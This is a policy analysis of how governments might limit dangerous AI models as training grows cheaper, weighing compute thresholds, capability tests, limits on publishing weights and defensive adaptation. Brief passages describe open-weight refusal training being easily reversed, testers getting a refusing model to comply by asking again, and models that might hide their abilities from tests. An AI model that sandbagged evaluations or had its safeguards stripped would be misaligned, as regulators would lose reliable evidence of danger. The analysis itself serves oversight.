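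The United States and China may agree on a definition of an incident before they agree on one of a capability. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which ones to report to each other. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country, while another expert expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. An incident is easier to define than a capability because it has already happened, often on the victim's own computers, where the victim can examine the evidence without access to the model. But a reporting channel would not limit what models can do, and it would give no warning of a dangerous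 model that had not yet caused an incident.

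## What can be done about dangerous models that are cheap to make?

A capability limit defines which models are forbidden, but a regulator can only test a model it knows about. Few companies can afford a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the data centers they use are hard to hide. If better methods bring the cost down to a few thousand dollars, a student with a rented chip could make a forbidden model. A government would then have to rely on keeping people from getting such models, making it harder to do harm with them, and preparing for the harm that still occurs.

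### How quickly training becomes cheap

Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability costs $1 million today, roughly MIRI's estimate for 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year and chip prices stay the same, the cost after t years is $1 million / g^t. The table uses the 2024 estimate of about 3 for g and Epoch AI's later best guess of about 10.

| Years from now | Cost if compute needed falls 3x a year | Cost if it falls 10x a year |
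|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | $333,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $111,000 | $10,000 |
| 3 | $37,000 | $1,000 |

At today's prices, $1,000 buys about 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 chip could perform in about a month. A cloud company would have no obvious reason to notice a customer renting one chip for that long.

Chips also get cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. If that continued, the costs after three years would be about $13,000 and $350. The paper's historical examples are closer to the slower rate. The cost of training a model to classify 93% of the pictures in a standard test correctly fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or almost 4x a year, including the effect of cheaper chips. In 2022, the company Mosaic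 claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of what the original had cost two years earlier, a fall of about 3x a year.

These figures cover the computing for one successful run, but not salaries, failed attempts or data collection. Small runs may also benefit less from new methods than large ones do. A student with $1,000 therefore probably couldn't make the model as soon as the table suggests.

### Who reaches an ability first

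Pilz and his co-authors describe two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. The performance effect is that anyone who spends the same amount as before gets a better model. Companies that spend the most therefore tend to discover new abilities first and can stay ahead as earlier ones spread.

For example, suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a training run that costs $100 million. If costs fall 3x a year, a firm with $1 million could reproduce it after about 4 years, and a person with $1,000 after about 10 years. At 10x a year, it would take them 2 and 5 years. By the time the firm catches up, the leading company's $100 million buys what would have cost $10 billion at the start. A regulator who watches only the biggest spenders would therefore usually see a new danger before it reached anyone else.

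One exception is that followers catch up if further improvement stops making a practical difference for the leaders. Another is that some dangerous abilities may appear first in small, specialized models. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. At MIRI's price, that much compute would cost about $100. If a similarly small model could help design a virus, a university laboratory might make it first, and there might be no warning from a larger company.

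The calculation also assumes that everyone has to train their own model. If a developer or a thief publishes a model's weights, anyone can have the ability without paying for the training. The ability is therefore likely to spread through a published model before training becomes cheap.

### How long the lead lasts

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, whose weights their developers keep private. For each day since January, it compared the best open-weight model available with earlier leading models and found the last date on which the leader was not clearly better. It used a generous standard, under which an open-weight model had caught up if it outscored the older leader in at least 5% of recalculations based on randomly redrawn benchmark results. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have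 the higher central estimate, the lag rose to six months.

The true gap could be even longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. Developers of closed models also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the index leaves those out.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The lag was longer for most of 2025, when AISI measured it at six to ten months. Epoch AI also found a short lag in general capabilities, but one that had grown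 slightly from its average of three months between 2023 and late 2025.

AISI cautioned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jump that closed models had made in April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provided part of the answer. It reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the same attack in one of ten attempts.

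By that measure, the lag was only about three months. But Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, about as many as Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. The most capable US models averaged 28.5. In another test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best models gained the most serious kind of control over the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. Because attackers can keep trying, the lag in reliability can overstate how much time defenders have.

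### Duties before publication

Anyone who wants to withhold an open-weight model has to do it before the model is published. AISI explains that after publication the developer can never again monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. People can make copies, remove the safeguards and run the model on private machines. MIRI's draft treaty leaves existing models in use, and MIRI concedes that a dangerous AI, once created, "may be impossible to contain".

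A developer that wrongly holds back a harmless model can publish it a few months later, but one that publishes a dangerous model can't take it back. This is a good reason to make developers rule out a dangerous ability before they publish a model, even if the law would let them sell access to it with safeguards. The limit for publication also needs a wider margin, because people can keep improving a published model.

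Testing achieves little if nobody has to act on the results. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American testers reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot published the weights anyway, as TechInformed confirms.

Chinese developers have since become more cautious. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive abilities of new models before releasing them. China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and its draft might also restrict the overseas use of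 "world-leading" language models. In early December, DeepSeek published safety conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

Reducing a model's dangerous abilities should protect people for longer than training it to refuse. Someone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. Restoring a missing ability takes suitable data and some skill, although a well-funded group may have both.

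A duty that applies before publication fails if even one capable developer is outside the law's reach or ignores it. It also has a drawback, because open-weight models let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their own needs and study its safety. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American companies publish more weights, on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. In return, antitrust law would let the companies cooperate against theft and distillation. The paper acknowledges that some models are too dangerous to publish, but predicts that others, possibly in a narrow range, will be both safe and good enough to compete with Chinese models.

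### Hosts, cloud providers and inference compute

After a model is published, a government can still impose duties on the companies whose computers people use to run or modify it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large cloud providers verify their customers' identities, watch for suspicious activity and develop ways to shut down harmful models quickly. These checks could catch someone who rents many chips to fine-tune a model for attacks, but would miss anyone who owns enough chips or rents them from a provider that doesn't check.

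How much this matters depends on the model's size. According to Moonshot, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even with each parameter compressed to half a byte, the model takes up 1,400 gigabytes, more than sixteen H100 chips can hold in memory. Most individuals who wanted to run it at a useful speed would have to rent hardware or use someone else's copy.

But smaller models are improving quickly. RedMonk reports that on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model scored about 15% in July 2023 and an 8-billion-parameter Granite model scored 93% in May 2026. At one byte per parameter, the newer model would take up 8 gigabytes, which many laptops can hold. School mathematics is far easier than a cyberattack, and models may have seen the questions in training, but the trend suggests that hosts can't rely on dangerous models staying large.

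Limits on inference compute work better against large campaigns than against single attacks. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models they came close to matching. An attacker with $1,000 could make about 20 attempts with GLM-5.2 or 800 with V4-Pro. Someone who wanted to attack 100,000 companies would need far more computing power, which a host would be more likely to notice.

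Organizations that use open-weight models also bear responsibility for securing them. In a joint paper, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They advise companies to check that a downloaded file matches the one its developer published and to add their own controls. These steps protect companies from tampered models but don't stop attackers, who have no reason to restrict their own copies.

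Governments could also use export controls. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that these can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Banning the export of a file that anyone can download would accomplish nothing. Controls on chips could limit how many copies of a model an adversary can run, though they would do little to prevent the use of a model small enough for a laptop.

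### Distillation and specialized data

Leading companies can slow their followers by making distillation harder. They can limit how many answers a customer collects, close accounts that seem to be copying a model, and share information about such accounts with competitors. These measures could lengthen their lead without any monitoring of the public. The companies want an antitrust exemption so they can cooperate in this way, according to the Manhattan Institute.

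The effect may be larger for dangerous abilities than for general ones. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind the US models at exploiting software flaws. Developers can't copy answers that the leading model refuses to give, so its safeguards may also keep some abilities out of models trained on its answers. But limits on distillation don't stop developers from discovering an ability independently. They also stop working once a model with the ability is open-weight, because anyone can then collect its answers in private.

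Controlling access to data would help most with narrow models. A model that designs viruses may need laboratory results that only a few institutions have, and those institutions could limit access to approved researchers. But information that is already public would remain available, and better methods reduce how much data a model needs. This approach would do little in cybersecurity, because a model can learn from the vast amount of public code and the published descriptions of its flaws.

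### DNA synthesis and other physical bottlenecks

Someone who wants to make a virus needs materials as well as instructions. Pilz and colleagues recommend controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders by the companies that make DNA. A company that does this compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms, and can refuse a suspicious order or ask the customer to explain it. The check works whether the customer's instructions came from a frontier model, a model trained for $1,000 or a textbook.

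The trial by Hong and colleagues supports this approach. Only about 5% of the novices with AI finished the central laboratory tasks, so physical work was still a serious obstacle even for people with the best models of mid-2025. But screening fails if one company skips it, and a biological design model might produce a harmful sequence too different from known ones for screening software to recognize. Cyberattacks have no equivalent bottleneck, because they need only a computer and a connection to the target.

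### Adaptation during the warning time

Another approach is to accept that an ability will spread and reduce the harm it does. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, and compare it to building flood defences instead of cutting carbon emissions. They divide it into avoidance, which makes harmful use harder or riskier; defence, which stops an attempt from succeeding; and remedy, which limits the damage if it succeeds.

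For an attack on a power grid, avoidance could mean countries agreeing to track and prosecute attackers. Defence could mean using AI to find and repair flaws in the grid's software. As remedies, hospitals could keep backup generators and engineers could practice restarting the grid. To choose among such measures, governments would have to identify risks, compare possible responses, carry out the best ones, measure whether they worked, and then repeat the process.

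Closed models are ahead of open-weight ones, which gives defenders time to do this if they can get access to the closed models. Anthropic has given selected organizations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, and OpenAI offers vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-6 Astra. Open-weight developers can also give defenders some advance warning. Z.AI alerted organizations to vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

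Suppose a closed model becomes able to exploit a flaw in hospital software, and an open-weight model can do the same six months later. If the software's maker takes one month to find and repair the flaw and hospitals take another three to install the repair, they finish two months before the open-weight model can exploit it. If installation takes nine months, the slower hospitals are exposed for up to four months. Either delaying the open-weight model or speeding up installation would close that gap, and a government may find it easier to help hospitals than to hold back every developer in the world.

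Defence is much harder in some fields than in others. Software flaws stay fixed once they are repaired, and defenders can use a stronger model than the attackers have. But Pilz and colleagues caution that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a biological agent designed with a weaker one. Four to seven months is also very little time for measures that need new laws, factories or international agreements. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking took decades to put in place after its dangers were widely known.

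### Whether a temporary limit is worth having

Supporters of capability limits can argue that a lead of even a few months makes the limits worthwhile. While only a few companies can make the most dangerous models, a regulator can test all of them without watching the public. Defenders can learn from the tests what to prepare for. Rules on publication and distillation may lengthen the lead. Pilz and his co-authors similarly expect oversight of the largest developers to address the most severe risks for a time.

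Critics reply that the limit only postpones the problem. Once an individual can train a forbidden model, a government has to either monitor millions of people or live with the model's capabilities, and by then it may have spent years on a rule that no longer works. Bernardi and colleagues consider it "impractical and undesirable" to apply a fixed capability limit to ever smaller developers, possibly down to individual citizens. They argue that limits on only the most capable models at any time would remain more practical, but would leave society to adapt to the capabilities those limits no longer cover.

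Both sides can agree that a limit delays dangerous models, but they disagree about how valuable the delay is, which varies with the danger. A six-month delay can be very valuable against cyberattacks, because defenders can permanently fix many security flaws in that time. It is much less valuable if nobody uses the time, or if attackers gain more from the next model than defenders do.

MIRI's case is different because MIRI fears a superintelligence that no defence could stop. If MIRI is right, a single cheap training run could be fatal, and neither backup generators nor software repairs would help. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last decades while researchers learn to control such a system, but they acknowledge that advances in AI or in how people develop it could make their treaty less effective. So even in MIRI's view, the limit is a way to gain time to find a solution.

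### The cost of wider monitoring

The cheaper a dangerous model becomes to make, the more innocent people a government has to watch to find its makers. Suppose a million people in a country train or fine-tune models in a year, and ten of them are making something dangerous. A monitoring system that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 10,000 innocent people, or more than 1,000 for every real case it catches. Investigators would have to search the computers of many innocent people to find the nine.

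MIRI's draft treaty avoids much of this at first, because it targets clusters of more than sixteen H100 chips. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few private citizens own that many. But if a single consumer graphics chip became enough to train a dangerous model, the same policy would apply to millions of people who bought one to play games. The draft also restricts what scientists may study, and inspectors would interview researchers to enforce those limits. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the risk is greater without a treaty.

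Adaptation can require surveillance too. Pilz and colleagues point out that protecting people from AI manipulation might involve monitoring their private messages, and that automated cyber defences might need direct access to sensitive networks. These measures could outlast the danger that justified them, and a government could use the same systems against its critics.

Controls intrude least when they apply to activities that few people have a legitimate reason to do. DNA companies can screen orders without reading anyone's messages, and cloud providers can check customers who rent thousands of chips without inspecting hobbyists. Monitoring private computers would be far more intrusive and, with so many false alarms, would probably work badly. Such monitoring would be easier to justify if one person with a cheap model could kill millions and no physical bottleneck or defence could prevent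 it. For abilities that dangerous, Pilz and his co-authors think governments may need to prepare moratoria on specific research before the models exist, while only a few developers could make them.

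## Should capability limits replace compute thresholds or work alongside them?

Most defenders of compute thresholds would use training compute only to choose which models to test, and would base any restrictions, including limits on release, on the test results. Critics therefore have to show that choosing by compute leads regulators to test the wrong models, or that regulators could choose better in some other way.

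### The case for compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that less accurate measures should trigger milder duties. Compute is only loosely linked to risk, so it can justify requirements such as notifying the government and testing the model, but costly restrictions should wait for the test results. A regulator could also require a few precautions from the start and lift them if the tests find no danger.

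Regulators already use such filters in other fields. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society, even though a large platform may be harmless. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the ecological risk in detail only if it does.

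Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. In a 2025 study for the European Commission's research service, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues estimate that a developer knows a model will exceed a threshold one to three weeks before the main training run, when it commits the chips. These runs usually take two to six months, so a regulator told of one at the start has time to prepare its tests.

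Outsiders can also check compute in two ways. They can multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of that speed the developer achieved, or use the rule of thumb based on parameters and training data. A cloud company could confirm the chips and hours without seeing the model. But the two estimates can differ by a factor of two even when a developer is honest. A developer that used 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP might declare 9 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold, and the discrepancy might be too small to prove that it lied.

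Erben and colleagues also propose investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. This check could expose a false declaration. It could also identify a model that the filter would otherwise miss because an honest developer trained it with very efficient methods.

Finally, training cost rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $70 million at 2024 prices, which few startups or universities could pay. Transformer argues that without a filter such as a compute threshold, regulators would require thousands of evaluations of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. This objection is strongest for slow tests such as laboratory trials. It is weaker for automated tests, since 100 runs on AISI's hardest simulated network would cost only about $17,000, excluding the cost of building the network.

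*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, also describes a compute threshold as a filter that needs regular updating. It adds that courts could use training compute as one sign that a developer should have foreseen harm. Heim co-wrote all three papers, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

### The case for replacement

Critics argue that compute thresholds increasingly miss highly capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding within months but probably used less than 10^26 FLOP. A company could also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and the group might be as dangerous as a large model even though each small model is below the threshold.

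Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used for generating training data, for failed attempts, or for a model's continued learning after release. If a covered model produces a more efficient design, a legislature would have to decide whether the law covers the next model built with that design.

Even people who defend compute thresholds as a filter disagree about which compute to count. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the first large training run, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more compute. A year later, Erben and colleagues proposed counting all computation that directly changes the finished model's parameters. By then, DeepSeek had spent about 20% of its R1 model's training compute on post-training.

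With a capability trigger, the regulator wouldn't need to know how many operations went into training a model. The law would cover a model that can take over a company network even if it was trained with little compute, and it would exempt a harmless model trained with a lot.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if duties begin only when a developer finds a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look for one. A compute threshold that triggers testing avoids this problem because the duty to test begins before anyone knows the result. Government testing could also avoid it, but only if the government tested every model or had another way to choose which ones to test.

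### What a filter saves and what it misses

Suppose developers release 1,000 new models in a year, 10 of them are dangerous, and a full set of tests catches 90% of the dangerous models tested. Testing every model would find 9 dangerous ones. If a compute filter selects 50 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones, testing those 50 would find about 7 at a twentieth of the cost. If the 50 include only 3 dangerous models, testing them would find fewer than 3.

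| Dangerous models the filter selects | Found by testing the 50 | Also found by testing the other 950 | Tests per additional find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 528 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 211 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 151 |

Whether the other 950 are worth testing depends on the cost of a test and the harm it prevents. Suppose a full set of tests costs $200,000, and each dangerous model that escapes detection has a one-in-ten chance of causing $1 billion in damage. Testing the other 950 would cost $190 million, and each additional dangerous model found would prevent an average of $100 million in damage. If the filter selects 8 dangerous models, the extra tests prevent $180 million in damage, slightly less than they cost. If it selects only 3, the extra tests prevent $630 million in damage and are worth running.

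If each set of tests cost $2 million, testing the other 950 models would not be worth the money even if they included all 10 dangerous ones. But if a single model could kill millions of people, testing every model might be worth almost any price.

A regulator could also screen the 950 cheaply. Suppose the filter catches only 3 of the dangerous models, and a $1,000 screening test flags 60% of the remaining dangerous models and 5% of the harmless ones. The regulator would then fully test about 51 more models and find 6 or 7 dangerous ones in total, for about a tenth of the cost of testing all 1,000. This assumes that the screening test and the full tests fail independently, but a model that hides its abilities might pass both.

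In practice, the regulator wouldn't know how many dangerous models its filter had missed. If 7 of the 950 models were dangerous and the regulator fully tested a random sample of 50, the sample would have about a 68% chance of containing no dangerous models. A clean sample would therefore be weak evidence that the filter was working.

A compute threshold is likely to miss more dangerous models as developers learn to reproduce a dangerous ability with less compute. It can therefore work well for discovering a new danger but badly for controlling its spread later.

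### Moving the compute line

For this reason, Erben and colleagues would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability. They recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that the regulator can examine each covered model properly. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP, at dates from August 2025 to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007, so a regulator would have struggled to plan its staffing around them.

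They consider three ways to keep the compute threshold current and tentatively prefer the third. The first is to set it automatically at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, but developers might then reveal or conceal large runs to move it. The second is for the regulator to review it twice a year, though developers could time their runs around the reviews. The third is for an expert office to monitor the field continuously and change the threshold when necessary, which needs permanent staff and gives developers less certainty.

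A compute threshold that rises automatically with the largest training run can quickly stop covering models with known dangerous abilities. Suppose the threshold is set at a tenth of the largest run's compute. The largest run uses 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and a model trained with exactly that amount has a dangerous ability. A year later, the largest run has grown fivefold and the threshold has risen to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If training efficiency has tripled, a developer can reproduce the dangerous model with about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifteenth of the new threshold.

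Erben and colleagues would rarely lower the threshold to catch such copies, because that would also cover many older models. They rely instead on the Commission's power to designate individual models, which works only if the Commission knows about those models.

They also describe two developments that would undermine the filter. Developers might keep improving existing models through post-training that uses little compute, or algorithmic efficiency might rise faster than spending on compute. In 2025, they saw no sign of the first. Epoch AI has since observed a year of progress without much growth in training compute, which suggests that at least one of the two may have begun.

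Transformer proposes raising the threshold after tests on a new generation of models find nothing dangerous. This would base the change on evidence, but the tests would have to be thorough, because if they missed a danger, the regulator would stop checking the models that posed it.

The final version of California's SB 53 dropped a plan to let the Attorney General update definitions and instead has a state department advise the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes a voluntary federal program that sets no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. The director can respond faster than a legislature, but developers get less warning.

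### Revenue, research spending and the company as a whole

A law can also apply to companies instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample text that would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become dangerous when the company's procedures fail, whereas a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory.

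Company-wide rules can address dangers that don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the monitoring software. A company might also combine a capable agent that lacks secret biological data with a weaker model that has it. If the law required regular reports on everything a company trains, stores or uses, it would cover research models like the one behind the Hugging Face breach, and nobody would have to decide whether an update had created a new model.

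Existing state laws mix the two approaches. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Illinois uses the same two thresholds and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

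Four invented developers show how the choice of trigger matters.

| Developer | Largest training run | Revenue | Research spending | California's SB 53 | $1 billion research trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company | 3 × 10^26 | $10 billion | $8 billion | All duties | Covered |
| Research company with no product | 2 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | Lighter duties | Covered |
| Technology group with older models | 5 × 10^25 | $50 billion | $1.5 billion | Not covered | Covered |
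| Small company copying a dangerous ability | 5 × 10^25 | $100 million | $50 million | Not covered | Not covered |

Revenue is a weak trigger for regulation because investors can fund a dangerous project for years before it sells anything, as in the case of the research company. Revenue better indicates whether a company can afford audits. A trigger based on research spending would cover the project earlier, but it would also cover the technology group, whose models may be harmless. Neither measure would cover the small company.

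Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to have trouble evading the rule by splitting their research among subsidiaries, because banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one. They are more concerned that a small company could build a dangerous model. They admit that they have no "very good answer" for regulating the models behind the frontier if dangerous abilities spread that widely, and in that case they favor large investments in protecting infrastructure.

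A law can combine the approaches by covering any company that has trained even one model above a compute threshold, then regulating everything the company does. This would reach small models made by the leading companies, but a company that had never trained a large model would still not be covered.

California has yet to settle many details of how its AI law, SB 53, will work in practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. The report describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Coverage therefore also determines which companies the state gets evidence from. A high revenue threshold spares small companies paperwork, but it means officials learn less about a research company that has not yet sold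 a product.

### A limit on the share of compute used for research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose slowing AI progress by shifting a company's computing power from making models more capable to other work, such as serving customers. In their example, a limit reduces the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research and development from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51% under the limit.

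The company would log each job its chips perform, including who started it and which model and data it used. Software and staff would then convert different chips' hours into a common unit and sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work. Capabilities work would include training stronger models, testing new algorithms, generating training data and using AI models to help with any of these. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish each category's share of computing time, its error estimate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects classified as other work. An outside auditor would verify the result.

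Auditors would need to know what the chips were doing, but nobody would have to measure a model's capability, predict what a training run would produce or decide where one model ended and another began.

An experiment that makes a model easier to monitor might also make it more capable, and Dean and Larsen would then count it as capabilities research. They concede that they can't define the category precisely. They think the exact boundary matters little if companies can't get large capability gains from work labeled as something else, but an auditor would have to judge whether that was true.

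They also think a company determined to cheat could defeat basic logging, and claim that extra checks could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 20% might be using 26%, nearly a third more.

A fixed share of compute also allows a company to do more research as it buys more chips. Once its total compute had grown 3.3-fold, 20% would equal the amount it had used for capabilities research before the limit. Better methods would let it learn more from each operation, and Barnett's data suggest that many useful methods take little compute to discover. The proposal could slow a company's progress for a time, but it would not identify dangerous models or stop anyone from using them, so regulators would still need capability tests.

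### Three combined designs

The following designs give compute and capability different jobs. The numbers are only illustrations.

| | Filter with screening | Company-wide testing | Adjustable compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone training with over 10^24 FLOP | Companies spending over $1 billion a year on AI research | Everyone |
| Before training | Planned compute; a forecast of average scores above 10^26 | Research spending, planned compute and expected abilities | Planned compute, which must be below the cap |
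| During training | Operations used | Dangerous abilities at every doubling of compute | Operations used, checked against chip records |
| After training | Screening above 10^24; full tests above 10^26 or if screening finds a warning sign | Dangerous abilities, again after major changes | Dangerous abilities of models near the cap |
| Effect of a dangerous result | Limits on release or use | A halt to training or limits on use | Limits on use and a lower cap |
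| Main failure left open | Harm during training; very cheap models | Dangerous models from smaller companies | A sudden jump in ability or efficiency |

Under the filter with screening, large developers would notify the regulator and protect their models from the start. Smaller ones would run an inexpensive test and face further duties only if the result was worrying. The regulator could raise the threshold for automatic full tests as frontier training runs grew, while still screening efficient models below it. This design interferes least with harmless work and suits dangers that begin when outsiders gain access. But it would not stop a model from escaping a test environment, and developers could soon make some dangerous models below 10^24 FLOP.

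Company-wide testing puts most of the regulator's effort into a few companies. Compute use would determine when outside testers examined checkpoints, and the testers could stop training if a model reached a capability limit set below the dangerous level. The company could not avoid the tests by training a smaller model or keeping a model for internal use. But a rival with a $50 million budget could copy a dangerous capability without being subject to the tests, so a government would also need rules for publishing models and defenses against those that spread.

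The adjustable cap is the strictest design, because developers have to stop at the cap even if their models seem harmless. The regulator would use capability tests to set the next cap. In the earlier example of checkpoint testing, a model became dangerous at a score of 80, the regulator set the limit at 70, and each doubling of compute added 6 points. If the best model trained at a cap of 10^26 FLOP scored 60, it would be 10 points below the limit, so the regulator could raise the cap to about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

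But developers will also find better methods before the next review. If efficiency triples in a year, that alone adds about 9.5 points to the score, so the regulator should leave the cap almost unchanged. If efficiency rises tenfold, the cap has to fall to about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator that expected efficiency to triple when it actually rose tenfold would allow a score of about 80, where the danger begins. More frequent reviews would reduce this risk, and a limit on capabilities research might too, but neither would help much against an ability that appeared suddenly between two tests.
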